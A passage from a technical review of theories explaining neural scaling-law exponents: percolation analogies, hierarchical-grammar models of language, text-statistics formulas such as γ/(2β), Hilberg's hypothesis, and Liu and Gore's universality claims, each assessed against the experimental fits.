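Later work has mostly applied the model to interpretability, the study of what networks represent internally, and has not tested its exponents on real data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply the capacity calculation to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split another network's activity into separate features. If common features are continuous, like positions on a circle, an autoencoder may keep refining them instead of finding rarer ones. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the relevant exponents for real networks.

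Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson turned the model into a synthetic dataset with known hidden variables. A network trained on two million points in 100 dimensions explained 88% of the variance in the targets, compared with 86% for a nearest-neighbour predictor and 39% for a linear one. They could also use a linear formula to read the hidden variables from the network's activity. They did not vary the size of the network or the dataset, so they did not measure a scaling law.

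They built the dataset by growing clusters with the rule for citations, giving each new point a one-in-three chance of starting a new cluster. They used this rule instead of simulating a lattice because it gives the same exponent of 5/2. Finding that exponent in real data would therefore not show that the data are at a critical point.

### When a resemblance becomes an explanation

Before assigning a system to a universality class, physicists require several exponents to agree across systems that differ in detail. Brill's model passes part of this test by deriving both the distribution of cluster sizes and their dimension from one assumption. But it implies that all high-dimensional data near the threshold have the same exponents, while Henighan and colleagues found smaller exponents for the same images at higher resolution. The model can account for such differences if the data are above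 the threshold, where the dimension d varies, but then it no longer predicts the exponent.

Another test is whether curves for different conditions coincide after rescaling. In high-dimensional percolation, plotting s^(5/2) times the number of clusters of size s against s·(1 − p/p_c)² puts the results for every p near the threshold p_c on a single curve. Researchers have since tried similar rescalings on the loss curves of language models, and some have proposed a universality class for the networks themselves. Such a collapse is stronger evidence than a fitted slope because the whole curve has to match.

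Critical systems also depart from their power laws in predictable ways when they are finite. In a random network of M points at its threshold, the largest cluster grows as M^(2/3), so with a thousand times as many points it is a hundred times as large. *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation* (2026) tests for this kind of size dependence in a neural network trained on two-dimensional percolation. On grids larger than those in training, the network's outputs changed with grid size as percolation theory predicts. A theory of neural scaling laws would likewise have to predict how the point where a power law ends shifts with the size of the network or the dataset.

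### How to claim a power law

Even the existence of a power law is easy to overstate. The common method is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 numbers from a distribution with an exponent of 2.5, and one version of this method returned 1.19. They recommend three steps instead:

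1. Estimate where the power law begins, since most hold only in the tail, and estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observations most probable.
2. Test whether the data could plausibly have come from that distribution.
3. Compare the power law with rivals, such as the log-normal distribution.

They applied these steps to 24 datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws, and ruled out a power law for some of them. For the rest, they could conclude only that the data were consistent with one. The standard error of the estimated exponent is the exponent minus one, divided by the square root of the number of observations in the tail. Estimating an exponent of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 22,500 tail observations.

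This method applies directly to the power laws that scaling theories assume, such as the frequencies of skills. For the groups of similar gradients in the Pythia model, the slope was measured over only a tenfold range of ranks. Loss curves need a different treatment because, as Newman notes, a power law can also relate two quantities, such as force and distance in gravity, and then there is no distribution to sample from. Fitting a curve is appropriate here, but a narrow range is just as misleading, especially when the exponent is small.

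A reducible loss of 1/ln X would not be a power law. But between X = 10^6 and X = 10^8, a power law with an exponent of 0.062 matches it to within about 1%, which is less than the scatter between many training runs. Extrapolated to X = 10^16, the same power law gives a loss 37% too low.

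## Language structure as the source of the exponent, 2024 to 2026

Percolation models treat inputs as sites on a random lattice, whereas linguists describe text as nested, with sentences made of phrases and phrases made of smaller phrases or words. From 2024, researchers used this nesting to explain why more data keeps improving a language model, and in 2026 they derived a formula for α_D that contains only quantities measured from text.

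### Texts that grow from a tree

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace one symbol with several others. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase", and another might replace "noun phrase" with "the dog". Applying rules until only words remain produces a tree. The sentence is at the root, the words are at the tips, and hidden symbols such as "noun phrase" are in between. If each rule has a probability, the grammar generates random texts.

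Realistic grammars are too complicated for exact analysis, so *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model. In its simplest version, every symbol becomes a pair of symbols one level down, so a text with three levels has eight tokens. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol can become any of m different pairs, which are interchangeable, like synonyms. The rules are drawn at random in advance, and no pair can stand for two different symbols.

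The original task was to name the root symbol from the tokens. Generating eight tokens takes three levels of rules, with 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of rule, so ten root symbols and ten rules per symbol give 10 × 10^7 = 100 million different texts. Two-layer networks, tested on texts of four tokens, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible texts. Deep networks with nearly fixed features, which behave like kernels, also needed exponentially more data as the texts got longer. With three levels and m rules per symbol, deep networks that learned features needed about m^3 examples per root symbol, or 10,000 in total for the eight-token texts.

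Depth helps because of the synonyms. Two pairs that stand for the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the root, so a network with enough data can treat them as one symbol. Replacing each pair with a single symbol halves the length of the text, and the next layer can repeat the step. The network needs roughly 10,000 examples for these relations to stand out from chance fluctuations in the training set. But the error fell in a single drop around that point and did not follow a power law.

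### More data, longer context

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, gave similar texts to networks that had to predict the last token from the others. Here the last token takes the place of the root symbol. Its correlation with an earlier token weakens with every level that one has to climb before their branches meet. For branches that meet ℓ levels up, the typical correlation is

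√((1 − f)/(v³·m^(2ℓ−1)))

where f = m/v is the share of all conceivable pairs that the grammar allows. A sample of D texts determines each correlation only to within about 1/√(v²D). The correlation exceeds this noise once D is larger than

D_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f)

Each additional level multiplies the data needed by m², because it adds one choice among m rules on each of the two branches. A network that has learned ℓ levels can use the previous 2^ℓ − 1 tokens to narrow the last token to about 1/(1 − f) + v·f^ℓ possibilities on average. The table shows the result for v = 32 and m = 8, the values used in one of the experiments.

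| Levels learned | Tokens of context used | Texts needed | Possible last tokens, on average | Upper bound on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 341 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | | 1.3 | 0.25 |

Since the number of levels learned is about ln D/(2 ln m), the term f^ℓ is a power of D, and the exponent is

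α_D = ln(1/f)/(2 ln m)

For f = 1/4 and m = 8, the exponent is 1/3, so 64 times the data should divide the reducible loss by 4. The power law holds only after several levels. In the table, the gap between the bound and its floor shrinks by factors of 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0, which are still rising toward 4. As in the quantization model, abrupt steps add up to a power law, but here each step depends on the one before.

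Three-layer transformers had steps in their learning curves near the predicted amounts of data. Cutting the input to fewer tokens made the loss stop falling at the corresponding step. More data therefore helped only by making more of the context usable.

A predictor that counted which token followed each passage would need every possible passage in its training data. The grammar in the table generates 67 million texts of eight tokens and about 10^15 of sixteen. A network that uses the hidden symbols needs only 1.4 million texts for eight tokens and 90 million for sixteen, because once it has inferred the symbol above a pair, it no longer needs the pair itself.

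Cagnetta and Wyart then tested the link between data and context on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, split into single characters. The correlation between characters n positions apart fell approximately as n^(−1.4). If the noise falls as D^(−1/2), the usable context grows as D^(1/2.8), so doubling the context takes about seven times as much data. Transformers with shorter contexts stopped improving at smaller amounts of data, as predicted. The learning curves for different context lengths coincided when rescaled by the predicted relation.

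The 2024 theory did not predict the loss exponent for real text. It assumed a fixed tree, equally likely rules and no ambiguity, and no one has proved that gradient descent finds the strategy the calculation assumes. Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allowed ambiguous rules, so the network has to work out the tree from the tokens. They proposed that correlations at different scales resolve the local ambiguities, and confirmed their predictions on convolutional networks and transformers.

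*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies data in which the rules at one level of the hierarchy follow Zipf's law. In classification, the error went through a long initial phase, whose length depended on the hierarchy, and then fell with Hutter's exponent for rare items, α/(α+1). In predicting the last token, Zipf's law changed the details of the curve, but the hierarchy still determined its overall exponent. If language resembles this model, the frequencies of separate facts or skills do not determine the exponent for language models, which contradicts the quantization model.

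### One dataset, two exponents

The exponent also depends on the network. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the text. A convolutional network that has learned which pairs are synonyms near the last token can use this knowledge everywhere else. It can then look for correlations between the last token and the hidden symbols, which are stronger than those with the distant tokens below them. Each additional level then costs a factor of m instead of m², and the exponent doubles to

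α_D = ln(1/f)/ln m

With v = 16 and m = 4, the theory predicts an exponent of 1/2 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks, and the measured curves followed both predictions. Transformers trained with plain gradient descent improved later than those trained with Adam but at the same rate. The researchers also trained networks that took input from the same neighbouring tokens as the convolutional ones but had separate weights for each position. These matched the convolutional networks for two steps and then slowed to the transformers' rate, so the shared weights explain most of the difference.

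The result weakens the claim that data alone determine the exponent. But the result may not carry over to language, because each layer of the convolutional networks matched one level of the tree exactly. Real sentences have trees of many shapes, and Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention's flexibility could be an advantage there. Their transformers were also simplified and had only attention layers.

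### From two statistics of text to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* keeps the link between data and context but does not assume a tree. For every pair of tokens, let a table C(n) record how much more often they occur n positions apart than they would by chance. The largest singular value of the table measures its strongest pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this value falls with distance as n^(−β). Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors proportional to 1/√D, so the pattern is visible only if

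n^(−β) > constant · D^(−1/2)

Solving for n gives the longest usable context:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The theory also needs to know how much a longer context is worth. Let H_n be the conditional entropy, the loss of a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It decreases as n grows and approaches a limit H_∞, the irreducible loss. The second assumption is that

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If a model made perfect use of the last n* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss would be H_n*. Substituting n* gives a reducible loss proportional to

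(D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

Real models also use the tokens within this range imperfectly. A perfect predictor gains H_(k−1) − H_k from seeing the token k positions back, which is proportional to k^(−γ−1). Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model gains nothing from it until D reaches a threshold proportional to k^(2β), and that the missing part of the gain then shrinks as (k^(2β)/D)^δ. Adding up the missing parts over the usable context gives

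D^(−δ) · Σ k^(2βδ−γ−1), with k running from 1 to n*

If δ is greater than γ/(2β), the most distant tokens dominate the sum, which grows as (n*)^(2βδ−γ), or D^(δ−γ/(2β)). Multiplying by D^(−δ) gives D^(−γ/(2β)) again. If δ is smaller, the nearest tokens dominate, the sum stays bounded and the loss falls only as D^(−δ). Therefore

α_D = min(δ, γ/(2β))

A network that learns quickly within its usable context has the exponent γ/(2β), which depends only on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernels, shallow networks and models that count passages to learn too slowly to reach this exponent, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. The random hierarchy model is a special case. With pairs at every level, it has β = log₂ m and γ = log₂(1/f), and these values reproduce the transformer exponent.

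### Measuring γ and β

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They could obtain β by counting pairs of tokens, but they could not obtain H_n by counting, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million contexts of just two tokens. They therefore trained language models and measured L_n, the loss on tokens that have exactly n tokens before them. This loss cannot fall below H_n, and for small n it stopped changing as the training set grew. The curves were similar for three kinds of transformer, for Mamba, which is a language model without attention, and for a method that searches the training text for matching passages.

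| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D = γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α_D, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α_D, twelve and eight datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The last two rows are 95% confidence intervals from transformers trained on increasing amounts of text, and all of them overlap the predictions. For TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times the data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and lowers the loss by about 35%. The fitted exponent for TinyStories declines as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the law to break down when the usable context approaches the model's maximum input length.

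The theory also predicts the whole family of curves L_n. Plotting n^γ·L_n against D/n^(2β) should make the curves for all context lengths n coincide, and for both datasets they approximately did. This is a harder test than matching a slope, although the researchers judged the overlap by eye. The overlap became visibly worse when they moved β outside its measured range. The exception was the LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best at β of about 0.65. The formula would give α_D = 0.25 for that β, but the model's loss still followed the prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

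They checked the assumption of fast learning on contexts of up to 12 tokens. Once the data exceeded ten times the threshold, every L_n approached its limit with an exponent greater than γ/(2β). They fitted the limit of each curve, and such fits are sensitive to the limit chosen.

The measurements of γ and β have weaknesses too. The central estimate of γ for WikiText uses only the three context lengths for which the losses had clearly converged. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the estimate of β uses only the first.

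Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the learning curves to total losses, without subtracting the floor H_∞. The two can still be compared, because if L(D) is close to H_n*, the slopes of the two total losses should differ by the same factor 2β. But 0.185 and 0.141 are comparable only with other exponents fitted without a floor, such as Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, so they do not contradict the 0.366 from the refitted Chinchilla data.

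With the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Extending it from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much data if the TinyStories value of β still applied. Nobody has measured whether it does, and other researchers argue that later training follows an exponent near 1/3 regardless of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula may hold only for one universality class of networks, and that a better class could exist, as their own results with convolutional networks on hierarchical data suggest.

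Other experiments tested how far real text resembles a tree. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) introduced tree-grams, which predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens level by level and learn the hidden symbols from text. On TinyStories, tree-grams matched the best estimates of the conditional entropy for passages of up to about eight tokens. On longer passages they did worse than deep transformers with the same number of parameters, though Das and colleagues think better training methods might close the gap. They also found that language models of several designs converged to the same values of H_n for passages of up to 32 tokens, which supports estimating H_n from trained models.

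### Hilberg's hypothesis

The power law for H_n is a version of an older idea in linguistics. Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's guessing experiments in 1990 and proposed that the entropy of a passage of n tokens is approximately

H_∞·n + constant · n^ν, with ν between 0 and 1

The second term is the predictive information of Bialek and colleagues. Its slope is proportional to n^(−(1−ν)), so γ = 1 − ν. Hilberg estimated ν at about 0.5 from passages of at most 100 symbols. Later researchers ran a compression program on collections of up to a billion tokens and got about 0.8. Their estimate varied little between languages, including those that do not use an alphabet. The measurements on TinyStories and WikiText correspond to ν = 0.675 and ν = 0.735.

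In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) connects Zipf's law to a neural scaling law through a chain of theorems. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, according to which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, which leads to the scaling law.

| Step | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- |
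| From Zipf's law to Heaps' law | Word frequencies do not change over time, and a word's earlier appearance does not raise its later probability too much |
| From Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis | The text refers to separate facts, each of which adds at least a fixed amount of new information |
| From Hilberg's hypothesis to the scaling law | Each parameter stores a limited amount of information |

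When word frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), the Heaps' law exponent is ν = 1/(α+1), the same as in the earlier count of distinct items among D examples.

To derive the entropy, Dębowski uses an artificial text he calls a Santa Fe process. It works like Hutter's endless list of items and labels, except that the items are facts and each label is a random yes or no. Only the first mention of a fact adds an unpredictable bit, so the additional entropy is proportional to the number of different facts mentioned, which Heaps' law gives. If ν is 0.8, ten times as much text mentions 6.3 times as many different facts, and the rate at which new facts appear falls by 37%.

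Limited data and limited parameters then restrict the model as in the quantization model, whose exponents α/(α+1) and α equal 1 − ν and (1 − ν)/ν. Dębowski proves only lower limits on the loss, so these values become upper limits on the exponents:

α_D ≤ 1 − ν and α_N ≤ (1 − ν)/ν

Dębowski's last theorem is more general than the quantization model because it applies to any source that satisfies a Hilberg-type lower bound, whether or not its tokens name separate facts. It concerns the worst case, which is the expected loss on the hardest passage of limited length after the training text. It includes compute only through a formal limit on information that Dębowski considers hard to justify, so it does not give a reliable exponent for compute.

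The earlier links in the chain are weaker. For common words in real text, α is close to 0, which would make ν close to 1, but vocabulary grows with an exponent of about 0.8. In the hierarchical model with Zipf-distributed rules, Zipf's law left the exponent for next-token prediction unchanged. This is compatible with the Santa Fe result because each symbol in the hierarchical model has a finite number of rules, so a network eventually sees them all, whereas a Santa Fe process has infinitely many facts.

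Dębowski's limit on α_D is γ, and it does not involve the correlations between tokens. The formula γ/(2β) gives a value below this limit when β is greater than 1/2, as it is on both datasets. The two would be equal at β = 1/2, where the usable context would grow in proportion to the data.

With ν = 0.8, the limits are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The exponents Kaplan and colleagues measured are within both limits, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.366 and 0.348 exceed them. If those fits are right, ν can be at most 0.63 for the text Hoffmann and colleagues used, which is lower than every estimate above except Hilberg's original one.

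## The claim that exponents do not depend on the data, 2025 to 2026

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the network and its loss function determine the exponents, and that the data mostly change the constants in front of the power laws. They propose separate laws for a network's width, its depth and its training time. The theories of language structure imply instead that different texts should give different exponents.

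### Features that share a space

A network of width m represents each token or concept as a list of m numbers, which is a direction in m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a width of a few thousand at most, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

To find out how much they must overlap, take ν directions of unit length and write the overlap (the dot product) of every pair in a table. The table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to ν. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at ν²/m. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) other entries gives

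mean squared overlap ≥ (ν − m)/(m·(ν − 1))

This is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 directions it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects the overlaps to the loss with a toy network that compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them. When one feature is present, the reconstruction of every other feature has an error proportional to its overlap with the one present. The squared error therefore falls as 1/m.

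Without superposition, the network would store the m most common features perfectly and ignore the rest. If the frequency of the k-th feature falls as k^(−(α+1)), the loss then falls as m^(−α), as in the quantization model. (Liu and colleagues write α for the whole frequency exponent, α + 1 here.)

They controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay. Positive weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, and negative weight decay pushes every feature's vector towards unit length. With 10,240 features, they tried feature frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially and linearly. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. Under strong superposition, all three did, with exponents close to 1.

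The exponent of 1 has a limit. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps as small as 1/√m, and rarer features overlap more. If those rarer features dominate the loss, it falls as m^(−2α). The trained networks followed the rule

α_m ≈ max(1, 2α)

where α_m is the exponent for width. When α is above 1/2, the exponent therefore does depend on the data. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 0, which gives an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their experiments and did not derive it.

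They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the table that turns a model's output into token scores, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, in a fit that allowed a separate floor for each family and test set. But the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Superposition is also not the only explanation for an exponent of 1, which Bahri and colleagues had already derived from random fluctuations in wide networks with little data.

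### Layers that average their errors

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the list of numbers it receives. Suppose ℓ layers each independently estimate the same correction. As in the lottery ticket theory, averaging the estimates divides the squared error by ℓ, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare this with two other ways a network could use its depth. Later layers could build more abstract features from the output of earlier ones, or the layers could be small steps along a smooth path, as in a numerical solution of a differential equation.

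Each layer of a Pythia model turns the list of numbers for a token by some angle. In the model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers turned 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles. The exceptions were usually the first tokens of documents. In deeper models the average angle was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the depth. This is evidence against the idea that layers build ever more abstract features, because a deeper network would then keep the same early layers and add new ones. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which does not suggest a smooth path.

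In tests, students with 6 to 48 layers learned from a teacher network with 128 layers. When the teacher's layers were unrelated to one another, the students' loss fell with an exponent of about 1 in depth. When the teacher's layers were identical, and so followed a smooth path, the exponent was also about 1 early in training but later rose to 3. An exponent of 1 in a language model could therefore come from averaging or from unfinished training on a smooth problem. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because of the unrelated updates.

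The loss also falls as one over the depth in the attention networks of Peng and colleagues, and the exponent barely changed with the data. Across seven input spectra, the error that all layers share approached its limit as a power law in depth, with exponents of 0.98 to 0.99.

### Softmax and nearly tied predictions

The law for training time follows from the softmax function and cross-entropy. Suppose that only two tokens can come next and that the one with the higher score always does. The network already ranks the two correctly, and the difference between their scores is β·z, where z depends on the input and β is the overall scale of the scores. The loss on that input is ln(1 + e^(−βz)), which is negligible unless z is smaller than a few times 1/β. If the density of z near zero is ρ, the average loss for large β is

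L ≈ ρ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−βz)) dz = (π²/12)·ρ/β

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to −dL/dβ, and so to 1/β². Then β³ grows in proportion to the training time τ, which is the sum of the step sizes, and

β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Halving the loss means doubling all the scores, which takes eight times as long because the gradient weakens as the predictions become more confident.

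*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* derives the same exponent for any number of outcomes, using a low-temperature expansion from physics. The data affect only the constant, as long as nearly tied tokens are neither unusually rare nor unusually common. If the density of z fell to zero in proportion to z, the calculation above would give an exponent of 1/2.

The law holds only while the scores are large enough to make the predictions peaked but still far smaller than those of the true distribution. The loss falls almost exponentially if the true distribution is flat, and also once the network is close to matching a peaked one.

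Experiments on a one-layer network with 32 inputs and 128 outputs mostly agreed with the derivation. With the best learning rate, the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3, and β grew with an exponent of 0.38 rather than the predicted 0.33. With weight decay, the loss still followed the 1/3 law although β hardly grew, so the derivation does not cover every case in which the law appears. The researchers attribute the law in that case to the rotation of the weights. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) adds that the softmax inside attention can contribute a τ^(−1/3) term.

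### One formula for width, depth and time

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by Liu and Gore, adds up the laws:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where the constants c may depend on the data, the architecture and the optimizer. Interactions between the terms should become negligible in large, well-trained networks.

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If we widen it by a small fraction δ and keep N fixed, the depth has to shrink by 2δ. The width term falls by a fraction δ and the depth term rises by a fraction 2δ, so at the best shape

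c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, and therefore m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best width is thus a fixed multiple of the depth, so N grows as m³ and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). Doubling the width and the depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight and halves both terms.

When a network sees its data only once, with a fixed batch size and peak learning rate, τ is proportional to D. The time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3), and the formula becomes the additive one with α_N = α_D = 1/3. With equal exponents, the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as

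C^(−1/6)

At this optimum, limited training accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

With constants fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the best width is about 64 times the depth. A model with 70 billion parameters would then have about 113 layers and a width of 7,200. Any width from 20 to 180 times the depth raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier finding that a network's shape hardly matters.

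### Refits and their range

*Neural Scaling Universality* mainly fits the formula with the exponents fixed at their predicted values, which tests only whether the data are compatible with them. It also reports fits with free exponents, which the table lists next to an earlier fit from the depth paper that used about 200 of the Chinchilla runs.

| Models | Width | Depth | Parameters | Data or time |
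| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pythia, four models | | | | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents are near the predictions, but the choice of runs affects them. The data exponents from the two Chinchilla fits differ by almost three standard errors. The parameter exponent for the Farseer models, a separately designed family, is about three standard errors below 1/3. The Farseer fit leaves out the 80 runs with the highest losses, on the grounds that the law does not yet apply to them. Liu and Gore chose that number because it made the fitted constants most precise.

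The evidence for the width and depth laws covers a narrow range of sizes. The Pythia fit uses the six largest models, which differ in width by a factor of five and in depth by a factor of little more than two. Liu and Gore acknowledge that this makes the result less conclusive than the one for time. In the Farseer models, width is proportional to depth, so no fit can separate the two terms. The check of the compute law is also partly circular, because the curves used to find the best N for each C already had exponents of 1/3.

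The constants are less certain than their errors indicate. For the same 235 Chinchilla runs, a fit with separate width and depth terms gives a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, while a fit with a single term in N gives about 24.

Networks that differ only in width provide a cleaner test. In the two-layer transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on web pages with the standard parameterization, the width grew 32-fold and N about 60-fold. For a fixed amount of data, the inverse-width law implies that the loss above its floor falls by a factor of 32, but their average exponent of 0.354 in N implies a factor of only about 4. Liu and Gore could reply that most of these networks are too narrow for the law, since they left out the two smallest Pythia models for a similar reason. But then it is unclear at what width the law begins to hold.

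### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. Nodes had about 13 neighbours on average. Each training sequence was a random walk that moved at every step to one of the current node's neighbours, chosen with equal probability. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node.

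This dataset contains no power laws. The nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss nevertheless followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

A program that counted how often each step occurred would improve faster with data than the transformers do. It would have about 98,000 free probabilities to estimate, so by the classical K/(2D) law its reducible loss would be about 49,000/D, with an exponent of 1. The transformers' smaller exponent must therefore come from the network or its training.

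The researchers then varied the data, using other graphs and the series of texts for which they had also estimated the irreducible loss.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters, α_N | Exponent for data, α_D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Same graph, unequal step probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Graph with a power law in links per node, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
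| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the text becomes simpler, the parameter exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.98, with nearly all of the increase between the one-layer text and the bigram text. The data exponent stays near 0.5. (The exponents in the table are averages of separate fits, and for the web pages they come from networks with the maximal-update parameterization. With the standard parameterization and other training settings, two-layer networks had exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data.)

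### Do the graph results support fixed exponents?

*Neural Scaling Universality* cites the graph experiments as evidence that the exponents are determined by generic mechanisms that do not depend on the details of the data. But the experiments support only the weaker claim that the loss can follow a power law when the data does not. The measured exponents are not fixed, since they range from 0.50 to 2.44 for parameters and from 0.41 to 1.36 for data. An inverse-width law also cannot produce the parameter exponents above 1, because the number of parameters grows at least as fast as the width.

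The graphs could be outside the universality class, since a network wider than the number of nodes does not need superposition, and a walker with many equally likely next steps does not produce peaked distributions. This could explain the result for the 1,000-node graph. But the largest departure comes from a graph with 50,000 nodes, about as many as there are tokens in a typical vocabulary, although a node there has about 80 neighbours. In any case, graphs outside the class cannot be evidence for its exponents. Liu and Gore say that nobody yet knows what determines the boundaries between classes, and until someone does, any unexpected exponent could belong to another class.

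The exponent of 2.44 is also the least certain number in the table. Its power-law fit had a squared error only three times smaller than the best exponential fit's. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the graph results required a careful search for training settings. But the difference in exponent between bigram text and web pages is about four times the spread of the separate fits, and both series used the same kind of network.

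Earlier measurements also count against fixed exponents. Henighan and colleagues found that the parameter exponent fell from 0.24 for the smallest images to 0.13 for the largest, although the networks all used softmax and cross-entropy. Both values are below 1/3, and Liu and Gore would have to explain the decrease through their mechanisms.

The graph results also do not prove that the data alone set the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may develop in a network's internal activity even when the data have none. They also suggest that larger networks may have loss landscapes in which gradient descent finds good solutions in fewer steps.

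### The exponent for data, early and late

For natural language, the dispute centres on the value of α_D. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19 from the formula γ/(2β), which uses only statistics of text. The Chinchilla runs give 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the refit, on either side of 1/3.

*Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that both may be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are flat and softmax is only weakly nonlinear, so the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions become peaked, and the 1/3 law applies.

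The Pythia models provide some support for the later stage. Their next-token predictions are peaked enough for the theory, and their time exponents were 0.31 to 0.37, excluding the first one or two checkpoints. The early stage has less support. When the true distribution is flat, the toy model produces a nearly exponential decline, not a power law with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore do not follow one model from the smaller exponent to the larger, which would be the direct test. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments on short stories, the fitted exponent became smaller with more data, whereas the proposal implies it should grow.

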